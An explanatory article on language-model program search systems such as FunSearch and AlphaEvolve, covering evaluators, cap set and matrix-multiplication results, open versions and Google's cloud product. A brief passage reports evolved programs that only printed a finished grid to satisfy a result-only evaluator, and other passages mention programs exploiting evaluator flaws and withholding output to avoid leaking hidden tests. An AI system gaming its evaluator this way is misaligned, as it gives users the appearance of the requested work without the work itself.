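# Language-model program search against automatic evaluators: what it shows about improvement without people

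## How a language model and an automatic scorer search for programs

Language-model program search finds computer programs by variation and selection. A large language model writes new versions of existing programs, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting material for the next round. Google DeepMind published the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023, and followed it in 2025 with a larger one, AlphaEvolve. The two systems have found new mathematical objects and faster code. Because no person rates the programs during a search, both systems are also part of a wider dispute about whether an AI system needs anything more than a measurable goal to improve.

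### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, covers only problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku is a familiar example, since it may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. The paper's main problem was the cap set problem.

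The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid that contains no line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and counting is modulo 3, so 0 follows 2. Three distinct points lie on a line exactly when their coordinates add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. Any set of points that contains no line is called a cap set. In four dimensions, the points correspond to the 81 cards in the game Set, and a cap set is a layout with no valid triple. The largest such layout has 20 cards.

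In the lecture *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi (2026), who co-wrote the paper, counts 6,561 points and about 7 million lines in the eight-dimensional grid. A computer can easily check a proposed cap set of 512 points. It goes through the set's 130,816 pairs, works out the one point that would complete a line with each pair, and looks for that point in the set. Finding the set by brute force is infeasible because there are around 3 to the power of 1,600 possibilities, according to Romera-Paredes and colleagues. Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6.

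The evaluator is the code that runs each candidate program the language model proposes and returns one or more numerical scores. These scores must reflect small improvements. If the goal is to find a large set of points, for example, a set of 9 must score better than a set of 8. Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

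### The loop

Before a search can start, a person has to supply the evaluator and a seed program, a working but often crude program for the search to improve on. FunSearch's developers found that results got a good deal better when they also wrote a skeleton, which is fixed code around the one part that the model may change. Then the cycle runs:

1. The system draws a few earlier programs from the program database, the store of everything scored so far, with a preference for high scorers.
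2. It pastes them into a prompt in order of score, worst first, and ends the prompt with the heading of a new function that has no body yet.
3. The language model continues the text and so writes the missing body. The prompt shows a version 0, an improved version 1 and an empty version 2, and the likeliest continuation is an attempt at something better again.
4. The evaluator runs the new program under limits on time and memory. The system throws away programs that crash, overrun or produce an invalid object.
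5. The evaluator scores the rest, often on several inputs, and combines the results into one number such as the mean.
6. The system stores the program with its score and goes back to the start.

A wrong proposal wastes only the time it takes to run, so the model can be unreliable and still useful. In FunSearch, the model's weights are frozen, and only the programs in the database carry over from one round to the next. In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's public account of the work, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) called the cycle "a self-improving loop", which is fair if "self" means the pool of programs.

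If the search runs this way for long, the database tends to fill with slight variants of one decent program, and the search stalls if no small change to that program helps. To prevent this, the system borrows a method from genetic algorithms and splits the population into islands, which are sub-populations that evolve separately. Each prompt draws on a single island, and the resulting programs go back to the same one. Every so often, the system wipes the weakest islands and restarts each from a top program on a stronger island, so good ideas spread slowly between islands.

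### Nine points by hand

In two dimensions the grid has nine points, from (0,0) to (2,2), and twelve lines. Some lines look odd on paper because they wrap round the edge. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line because their first coordinates add up to 3 and so do their second coordinates.

A skeleton for this problem can build its cap set greedily. It sorts the points by a number, the priority, then walks down the list and keeps every point that does not complete a line with two points it already holds. The model may rewrite only the function that assigns the priorities. In Python, without the small helper functions:

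```python
def priority(p):                  # the model may rewrite this function
    return sum(1 for c in p if c != 0)

def build(points):                # skeleton: the greedy builder
    cap = []
    for p in sorted(points, key=priority, reverse=True):
        if all(third(p, q) not in cap for q in cap):
            cap.append(p)
    return cap

def evaluate(points):             # evaluator: check the set, return the score
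    cap = build(points)
    return len(cap) if has_no_line(cap) else None
```

Here `third(p, q)` is the point that completes a line with p and q. This priority function counts non-zero coordinates, so (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) come first with priority 2, then four points with priority 1, and (0,0) comes last.

The builder takes (1,1) and then (1,2), which rules out (1,0) because the three points would add up to (3,3). Next it takes (2,1), which rules out (0,1) and (0,0). It then takes (2,2), which rules out (0,2) and (2,0) and leaves no points to add. The check finds no line among the four chosen points, so the evaluator returns 4.

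Four is the best possible score. Suppose a cap set had five points. Each of the three rows is a line and can contain at most two of them, so the rows must contain two, two and one. Three other lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and the remaining four points all lie on those lines. At least two of the four must therefore be on the same line, which then contains three points of the set, and a cap set does not allow that.

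On a grid this small the priority function makes no difference, because every order of the points gives a set of four. In three dimensions it does. The function above and a seed function that returns 0 for every point both give 8 points, while the largest cap set has 9. A function that returns 1 when the third coordinate equals x² + y² modulo 3, and 0 otherwise, gets all 9. If a model happened to write that function, the evaluator would return 9 instead of 8, and the function would go into the database and start to appear in prompts.

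### Why search for a program

A short program can describe a huge object as long as the object has a pattern. One of the sets FunSearch eventually found contains 237,984 vectors, and the priority function used to build it takes about twenty lines. Having the model write out the list of points instead would work well enough for nine points, but not for a set this large. A search over short programs also tries patterned objects first.

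Romera-Paredes and colleagues hypothesize that this bias explains much of their success. They argue that most problems people care about are highly structured, so good solutions should have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. But if the largest cap set in some dimension has little or no pattern, a search that favours short programs will probably miss it.

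The greedy skeleton handles the routine parts of the program, so the model cannot get them wrong. As Fawzi points out, the skeleton never returns an invalid set, so every priority function that runs earns a usable score. It can still build any cap set, because a priority function that returns 1 on the set's points and 0 elsewhere makes the skeleton collect all of them.

A program also gives people something to read, and in FunSearch's best results that turned out to matter a great deal.

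### FunSearch

FunSearch descends from genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes to their code. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes how newer systems keep that field's evolutionary operators but carry them out by prompting a language model. FunSearch's closest forerunner is *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model to mutate programs for simulated walking robots. The model could repair a function with five planted bugs in one step, while none of 100,000 random mutations succeeded.

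FunSearch evolved one function and left all the other code unchanged. The DeepMind team used Codey, a publicly available code model from Google's PaLM 2 family, with no further training on the problems. They chose a fast model over a better, slower one because the results took on the order of a million samples. Each prompt contained two earlier programs, and the model wrote four continuations of each prompt. Typically, fifteen copies of the model produced programs while about 150 processors ran them. For cap sets, each run was limited to 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.

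The database had ten islands, all starting from the same seed. Every four hours the system emptied the five islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. Inside an island it grouped programs with identical scores on every input into clusters, and drew cluster i with probability

`p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)`

where s(i) is the cluster's score and the sum runs over all clusters j. The "temperature" T starts at 0.1, sinks towards zero as 30,000 programs accumulate, then jumps back to 0.1. These settings make for very steep selection. Even at T = 0.1, a cluster one point ahead of another is e¹⁰ times, or about 22,000 times, as likely to supply the next prompt. Prompts therefore come almost entirely from the top of each island, and most of the variety has to come from the islands' separate histories. Within a cluster,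 shorter programs have better odds.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that one program-search experiment with two million samples from the open model StarCoder would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware.

### The cap set results

For cap sets, the seed function returned 0 for every point. In eight dimensions that yields a set of 256 points, all those whose coordinates use only the same two of the three possible values. FunSearch found a set of 512, beating the previous record of 496, though in only 4 of 140 runs. In dimensions 3 to 7 it matched the best known sizes.

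*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that one finite example is enough to prove that an eight-dimensional cap set can have more than 496 points, and that anyone with the 512-point set can check it.

The winning function was also partly readable. It raised or lowered a point's priority depending on whether the entries in certain mirror pairs matched, each pair being one entry counted from the front and its counterpart counted from the back. The researchers used this pattern to work out what the set contains: 128 points with no zeros, 256 with exactly four non-zero entries, and 128 with five. The part with no zeros consists of exactly the points where at least two of three mirror pairs match. The researchers could then write the set down as an explicit construction, and they saw a resemblance to the Hill cap, the optimal 112-point set in dimension 6.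 They also found it odd that the priority function ignores which points the builder has already chosen, but letting it use that information did not improve the results.

The other result concerns how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension. If c(n) is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, then the n-th root of c(n) approaches a constant C, called the capacity, as n increases. Mathematicians want to know the value of C. It is at least 2, because the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set of size 2ⁿ, and at most 3, because the whole grid has 3ⁿ points. Jordan Ellenberg, later a co-author of the FunSearch paper, and Dion Gijswijt lowered the upper bound to 2.756. Any single cap set gives a lower bound, because the product of two cap sets is again a cap set. The 512-point cap set gives a bound of only about 2.18, the eighth root of 512, and Tyrrell (2022), in *New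 Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had already reached 2.2180 with a cap set in 56,232 dimensions.

Such strong bounds come from admissible sets, which are rules for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Each string has length n and exactly w non-zero entries, and no two strings have the same set of non-zero positions. For any three of the strings, there must be at least one position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. For a given n and w, a larger admissible set gives a better bound.

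FunSearch evolved a priority function for choosing these strings and used it to find a full-size set with n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that the code treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. They wrote a new skeleton that looked only for sets with this symmetry, which made the search space far smaller. New runs raised the bound to 2.2194 with n = 15, and then to 2.2202 with n = 24.

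The team also tried a conventional solver, CP-SAT, on admissible sets, in 1,024 parallel runs of at least 50 hours each. On its own, the solver reached n = 9 but failed at n = 10, while FunSearch without the symmetry reached n = 12. With constraints Tyrrell devised by hand, the solver reached n = 11. This is decent evidence for searching over programs when the object is large. The headline comparison, FunSearch's 15 against the solver's 11, is less clean because the FunSearch runs used the symmetry and the solver runs used Tyrrell's constraints instead.

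Before Tyrrell, only Calderbank and Fishburn in 1994 and Edel in 2004 had improved the bound since 1970. It has improved several times since FunSearch. *X-evolve* (2025), another language-model search, raised it slightly by using longer admissible strings. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) lists a further improvement by Naslund, to 2.22175, and then gives a bound well above that.

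| Year | Lower bound on C | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues (FunSearch) |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | *X-evolve* |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues correctly described their step as the largest in 20 years, but the only other step since Edel's in 2004 was Tyrrell's. Edel's gain was about three times the size of FunSearch's, and FunSearch closed roughly 0.4% of the gap between Tyrrell's bound and the ceiling of 2.756. In the accepted manuscript, Romera-Paredes and colleagues called their results "the first discoveries made for established open problems using LLMs", but they softened this slightly in the published abstract, writing only that such discoveries are possible. Lu, an independent researcher, reported a bound in a preprint using a different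 idea, a recursive construction that allows lines inside its small building blocks and excludes them from the finished set. If Lu's bound is correct, it exceeds FunSearch's by about four times as much as FunSearch's exceeds Tyrrell's.

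## What changed from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve can change a whole file of code, where FunSearch could change only one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept FunSearch's basic loop but rebuilt almost every part of it. Their own summary of the differences looks like this:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | one function, 10 to 20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
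| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators at once |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Choice of model | small; larger ones did not help | benefits from the strongest models |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve can use slow tests because it needs far fewer samples. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to score a single program, about 300 times FunSearch's limit of 20 minutes. At those rates, scoring 3,300 programs with AlphaEvolve takes about as much computing as scoring a million with FunSearch. The extra time matters because some evaluators have to train a neural network or run a long search to produce a score.

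### Inside AlphaEvolve

The user puts one comment before and another after each block of code that may change. Everything outside the blocks is the skeleton. A program can have several blocks, so a single proposal can change, for example, both the design of a neural network and the way it trains.

The model normally returns edits instead of a complete program. Each edit contains a passage to find in the current program and a passage to put in its place. In the three-dimensional cap set example, this edit would replace the 8-point function with the 9-point one:

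```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return sum(1 for c in p if c != 0)
=======
    return int(p[2] == (p[0]**2 + p[1]**2) % 3)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Edits let the model change a long file without copying out hundreds of lines that stay the same. Successive edits can also build up to a large change. In a search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation routine, and 15 mutations changed the routine's optimiser, starting values, loss function and settings.

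An AlphaEvolve prompt contains the program to change, several other programs as inspiration, and their scores. It can also include a program's output, and the user can add instructions, equations or research papers. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt contains an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.862 and an earlier one with 0.796. The model outputs a short argument for a larger network and stronger regularisation, followed by the edits. AlphaEvolve can also vary the prompts by choosing at random between alternative wordings that the user has written.

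In an extra step, the model can suggest instructions and context for its own future prompts. AlphaEvolve keeps these suggestions in a separate database and evolves them much as it evolves the programs.

AlphaEvolve originally used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one. Besides saving money, the weaker model may improve the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety.

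AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages, from easy to hard, to weed out bad ones before running a full test that may take hours. A program moves on only if it does well enough in every earlier stage. For cap sets, the stages could be dimensions 3, 6 and 8. Testing in stages could reject a program that does poorly in dimension 3 but would have been excellent in dimension 8.

In AlphaEvolve, part of the evaluation can come from a language model. The user can have the model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as how simple a program is, and AlphaEvolve can use the grade as an extra score or as a reason to discard the program.

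Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest this may be because programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, so showing them together gives the model more ideas.

The program database has to preserve this variety. FunSearch relied mainly on islands, and AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each kind. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the archive works in a later system. The evaluator measures one or more traits of each program, such as its complexity, and the system divides each trait into ranges. Two traits with ten ranges each give a grid of 100 cells. A new program goes into the cell that matches its traits only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than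 the one already there.

Suppose a 200-line program scores 9 and a 15-line program scores 8. If the database kept only the top scorers, the short program would soon disappear. A grid that sorts programs by length keeps it until a better short program replaces it, so the system can continue to use it in prompts. FunSearch's clusters protected such programs less because they grouped programs by score alone.

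Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database algorithm in one sentence and do not name the traits it uses. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits.

### Evolving an object, a constructor or a search procedure

Users of AlphaEvolve also have to decide what the evolving code should do. Take the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. There are three main options:

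- **The object itself.** The candidate is a list of 26 centres and radii, and the model changes the numbers.
- **A constructor.** The candidate is a program that places the circles by a rule. For example, it could put 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and squeeze a circle of radius 0.041 into one of the gaps, for a total of 2.541.
- **A search procedure.** The candidate is a program that receives an arrangement and a time limit, and looks for a better arrangement. It might nudge circles at random and keep the changes that help.

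The grid is easy to describe, but it falls well short of the previous record of 2.6340, which AlphaEvolve raised to 2.6358. FunSearch's cap set programs were constructors. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors work best when good solutions are highly symmetric, because the code can then be short, and that search procedures work better when good solutions lack that symmetry.

Georgiev and colleagues give another reason to evolve search procedures. Asking a language model for a new program is vastly slower than making a small change to an object and checking it. When checking is fast, an ordinary search that tries enormous numbers of small changes can be hard to beat. If the model writes a search procedure, one slow call produces a program that can try millions of objects on its own.

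These procedures can also build on each other's results. In simplified form:

```python
best = simple_start()
while budget_left():
    procedure = model_writes_procedure(database)
    result = run(procedure, start=best, seconds=1000)
    database.add(procedure, score(result))
    if score(result) > score(best):
        best = result
```

Each procedure starts from the best object so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Procedures that make large changes tend to do best early on, when the object is crude, while those that make fine adjustments do better later, when it is already good. Several procedures often contribute to the final object, so running only the last one from a crude start may not reproduce it.

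Georgiev and colleagues used this approach when they wanted a good construction and did not need to understand how the program found it. The programs' search procedures are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the constructions. When the team wanted a general pattern, they had AlphaEvolve write a single program to handle every problem size n and scored it over a range of sizes. This was harder, but one of the constructions inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the study.

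### Open versions

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so other developers have built their own versions. OpenEvolve follows the original most closely, with a MAP-Elites archive, islands that periodically exchange programs, and prompts that include a parent program, with other programs as inspiration. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another island-based system, which its developers ran with open-weight models.

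Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, show what a small team can do with OpenEvolve. They tried to place as many 1s as possible in a grid without any three rows and three columns meeting only in 1s. For each grid size, they ran at least three phases of 100 iterations and gave a stronger model more of the work in later phases. Each size cost about $15 to $30. They determined three previously unknown values but matched only four of the seven known values they tried.

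The goal was to evolve algorithms that build the grid, but two of the seven programs behind the three new values and four matches did little more than print a finished grid. A user can ask for a program that constructs an object and get one that already contains it, because the evaluator scores only the result.

ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, aims to find good programs with fewer samples. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe several ways of choosing the next parent program. One of them gives program i the weight

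`w(i) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(F(i) − M))) × 1/(1 + N(i))`

where F(i) is the program's score, M is the median score, N(i) is the number of offspring the program already has, and λ controls how strongly the score counts. A program with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good program with none. This spreads attempts much more widely than FunSearch's steep selection did.

ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid testing near-copies. It converts the code of each new program into a list of numbers and compares it with those of earlier programs. If the similarity to any program on the island exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. ShinkaEvolve shifts its calls towards the models that have recently produced the largest improvements, and it periodically summarises what has worked and adds advice to later prompts. On the 26-circle problem,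 it beat AlphaEvolve's result with about 150 samples. The winning program searched for a solution by starting from a spiral and refining it.

### Training the model during the search

All the systems described so far keep the model's weights fixed. TTT-Discover changes them during the search, so the model learns from its attempts at the problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps on each problem. In each step, the model made 64 attempts from each of eight starting points, 512 in total. The evaluator scored them, and the system then updated the weights. A run cost about $500.

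The training has an unusual aim. Standard reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a search for a record needs only one outstanding solution. Suppose four attempts score 0, 10, 10 and 11. The average is 7.75, so standard training would encourage all three of the better attempts, and the 11 only slightly more than the 10s. TTT-Discover instead gives each attempt a the weight

`w(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / average of exp(β × R)`

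where R(a) is its score and β controls how strongly the best attempt stands out. It encourages attempts whose weight is above 1 and discourages the rest. If β is 5, the 11 gets a weight of about 3.9 and each 10 gets about 0.03, so the model learns from the 11 and moves away from the 10s. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes, because a value that is too high makes early training unstable and one that is too low leaves almost nothing to learn from late in the run.

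To choose a starting point, TTT-Discover scores each earlier solution by the best result it has led to, whereas comparable methods use the average. It also adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely started from.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the model to solve one problem and do not aim to make it better at others. The model improves in a stronger sense than in AlphaEvolve, but the design gives no reason to expect the improvement to carry over to the next problem.

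Three papers published in October 2026 apply learning to other parts of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, which saves the computing needed to train the larger model that writes the code. *HarnessTTT* trains a model to improve the harness, the set-up through which a fixed model works on the task. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* keeps the weights fixed and updates an external memory of what the search has tried, also to save computing.

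### Agents that run their own experiments

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model cannot run a program while writing it. Its only information about how programs behave comes from the evaluator's results in later prompts. AgenticEvolve, built by Peng and colleagues, puts a persistent agent in charge of each island. The agent is a language model that keeps one conversation going throughout the search and can edit files, run code and read the output before submitting a program.

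One of their test problems was bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program must immediately choose a bin for each. The agents could not see the 100 sequences of items the evaluator used, but they knew the range of item sizes and the bin capacity, so they could generate their own sequences and test ideas on them. Each of the three agents could submit 30 programs and run up to ten experiments before each submission. Peng and colleagues report that the same set-up produced better programs with the experiments than without them.

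The evaluator returned the scores or, after a failure, the type and location of the error. It withheld anything the program printed, because printed output could have given the agent information about the hidden sequences.

AgenticEvolve keeps the archive and the islands, but its agents choose which earlier programs to build on, including programs from other islands. Peng and colleagues also describe designs that give agents more control, such as ReASearch, in which a single agent decides what to evaluate and no separate program controls the search.

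### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened it to all Google Cloud customers on July 9, 2026. A customer has to supply an evaluator that always gives the same program the same score and a seed program with the changeable parts marked (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Google provides the models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*). The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers, which receive candidate programs from Google and send back scores.

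Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out requests in plain language and incomplete code, and recommends existing methods for problems they can solve exactly, such as linear programming. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises against using a nearly optimal seed program because it leaves little room for improvement. It also recommends three to five scores that vary continuously, since a simple pass or fail gives the search little guidance. The default budget is 100 programs and the maximum is 100,000.

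Much of the customer's work goes into deciding what to score. The Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its 28-day demand forecasts. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the first seven days and over the full period, with a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, since those could leave the company short of stock. Coolblue says that 200 iterations reduced its forecasting error by more than 5%. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that all the performance figures in the announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

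Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers to give any incorrect program a failing score, however fast or efficient it is, and calls this the main defence against programs that exploit flaws in the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* tells customers to expect several runs for most interesting problems, and to adjust the background information, the marked blocks and the scores between runs.

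## The case that a measurable goal is enough for improvement without people

Language models make confident mistakes, and normally a person has to catch them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve catch them by running the code instead. The most optimistic view of these systems is that if a computer can calculate the score by itself, a search can keep improving for as long as someone pays for the computing, and can find knowledge that no person had.

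### The argument from machine feedback

Novikov and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve runs every program, so it can discard the model's wrong suggestions before anything else builds on them. If 90% of a model's changes are sound, a chain of 15 changes, the number that led to AlphaEvolve's new way of multiplying matrices, would be entirely sound only about 21% of the time without checks. With a check after each step, a bad change wastes one run, and the search continues from the last good program.

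The model doesn't have to be right very often. If one suggestion in 1,000 is an improvement, 5,000 suggestions will include at least one improvement with a probability of more than 99%, and more computing produces more suggestions. A program's score depends on what the program does when it runs, so a search can find something that was in no training text. Novikov and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve is "a compelling demonstration" that machine feedback can keep extra computing useful to the point where it leads to new discoveries.

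Georgiev and colleagues tested the effect of extra computing on one problem, an inequality about how flat the convolution of a function with itself can be. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the published bound much sooner than runs with two, but used more model calls in total. The results were noisy, and the team had picked this problem because it was quick to score. A cheap model could beat the bound for a few dollars. The experiment shows that more computing gets faster results on an easy problem, but it doesn't show that enough computing will solve a hard one.

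Novikov and colleagues don't claim that AlphaEvolve works without people. In their diagram, a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". They say its main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, and they exclude tasks that require manual experiments. They also describe training future models on AlphaEvolve's results as a natural next step.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by the prominent reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes much broader claims for learning from feedback. As Sans summarises it in *Entry #3*, they expect AI agents that learn on their own from interacting with the world to reach superhuman capabilities. Sans is a harsh critic who thinks the essay is highly speculative and that it dismisses serious obstacles. AlphaEvolve supports only part of Silver and Sutton's thesis, because its model doesn't learn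 during the search and its "world" is code that returns a score within seconds or hours. Mathematics with an exact check is also about the most favourable setting for the thesis, so success there is weaker evidence for it than failure would have been against it.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, because each of the 16 entries in the product is a sum of four products. For 2×2 matrices the ordinary method needs 8, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his method for a product C = AB:

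```
p1 = a11 (b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22
p3 = (a21 + a22) b11
p4 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 − b11)
p7 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6        c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                  c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3
```

For example, p1 + p2 equals a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves a11·b12 + a12·b22, the correct value of c12.

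Strassen's method never swaps the order of two factors, so it still works when the entries are matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Multiplying two such matrices takes seven products of blocks, and each product takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49.

Mathematicians study these methods as ways of taking a table apart. For 4×4 matrices, the table T has three dimensions and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. Cell (i, j, k) contains 1 if the i-th entry of A times the j-th entry of B is part of the k-th entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Each multiplication in a method like Strassen's takes a weighted sum of A's entries, multiplies it by a weighted sum of B's entries, and adds the result to C's entries with a third set of weights. If the weights are u, v and w, a method with r multiplications has to satisfy

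`T(i,j,k) = u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + u₂(i)v₂(j)w₂(k) + … + uᵣ(i)vᵣ(j)wᵣ(k)`

for every cell. The smallest r for which this is possible is the table's tensor rank. Finding a method with 48 multiplications means finding 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 equations at once. Checking one only means adding up 48 terms in each cell. The search is hard enough that nobody knows the rank even for 3×3 matrices, where the best method has used 23 multiplications since 1976.

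AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights numerically, starting from random values and adjusting them to reduce the difference between the sum and T. The evaluator scored each program by the lowest r it reached on a set of matrix sizes, and by how many of its random starts reached that r. It rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before the check, so a method that was only approximately correct could not pass. During the search, AlphaEvolve added random noise to the program, along with occasional replacement of weights by random values and a penalty that pushes weights towards integers and half-integers.

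A saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when the method works on blocks, then on blocks within blocks. For matrices with n rows, where n is 4ᵏ, Strassen's method needs 49ᵏ multiplications and the new one needs 48ᵏ. In terms of n:

`49ᵏ = n^(log₄ 49) ≈ n^2.807        48ᵏ = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792`

The saving is 2% at n = 4 and about 12% at n = 4,096, after six levels of recursion. The new method is a record for its size but not for matrix multiplication in general, because theorists have long had methods with exponents below 2.4, although those are faster only for matrices too large for any computer.

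### Where fewer than 49 was already possible

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, an earlier system based on reinforcement learning, found a method that uses 47 multiplications in the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0. The method relies on cancellations that don't happen with ordinary numbers.

Mathematicians could also get below 49 with ordinary numbers by giving up recursion. A trick due to Shmuel Winograd uses the identity

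`a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂`

to compute two products with one new multiplication, since a₁a₂ depends only on A and b₁b₂ only on B, and the same values serve a whole row or column. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 multiplications for the entries of the product, 8 for the rows of A and 8 for the columns of B, which makes 48. But the identity needs b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂. That is true of numbers and generally false of matrices, so the trick cannot be applied to blocks and doesn't lower the exponent. The record that AlphaEvolve broke was for methods that work at every level, over number systems such as the rationals, reals and complex numbers.

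The new method also had a practical drawback at first because its weights included complex numbers. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so multiplying two real matrices could take up to 144 real multiplications, far more than Strassen's 49.

Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers a month after the white paper appeared. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

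`(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W`

A method for the altered matrices on the left therefore gives a method for A and B with the same number of multiplications but different weights. They found a choice of U, V and W that makes every weight rational. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, which includes the real numbers but not the field with two elements. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix with 63 multiplications.

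Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, then searched the same family of equivalent methods for one with smaller rounding errors. If the size of a matrix is measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, their error bound grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for the first rational version. As far as they know, no other fast method is as accurate by that measure, although Strassen's still has the better guarantee if size means the largest entry. Each step of their main version needs 284 additions and simple scalings, compared with 48 additions for the ordinary method, so it saves nothing on a single pair of 4×4 matrices of plain numbers. It helps when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying blocks takes far more computation than adding them.

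### An earlier method with 48

Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex 4×4 matrices, ending a 56-year wait. But Kaporin had already reported one in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024), which he submitted in March 2024, 14 months before the white paper. The Brent equations are the 4,096 conditions above. Kaporin cut the number of equations and unknowns severalfold, then solved the rest by nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique. He also reported a 32-multiplication method for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix, for which the white paper gives the previous record as 33.

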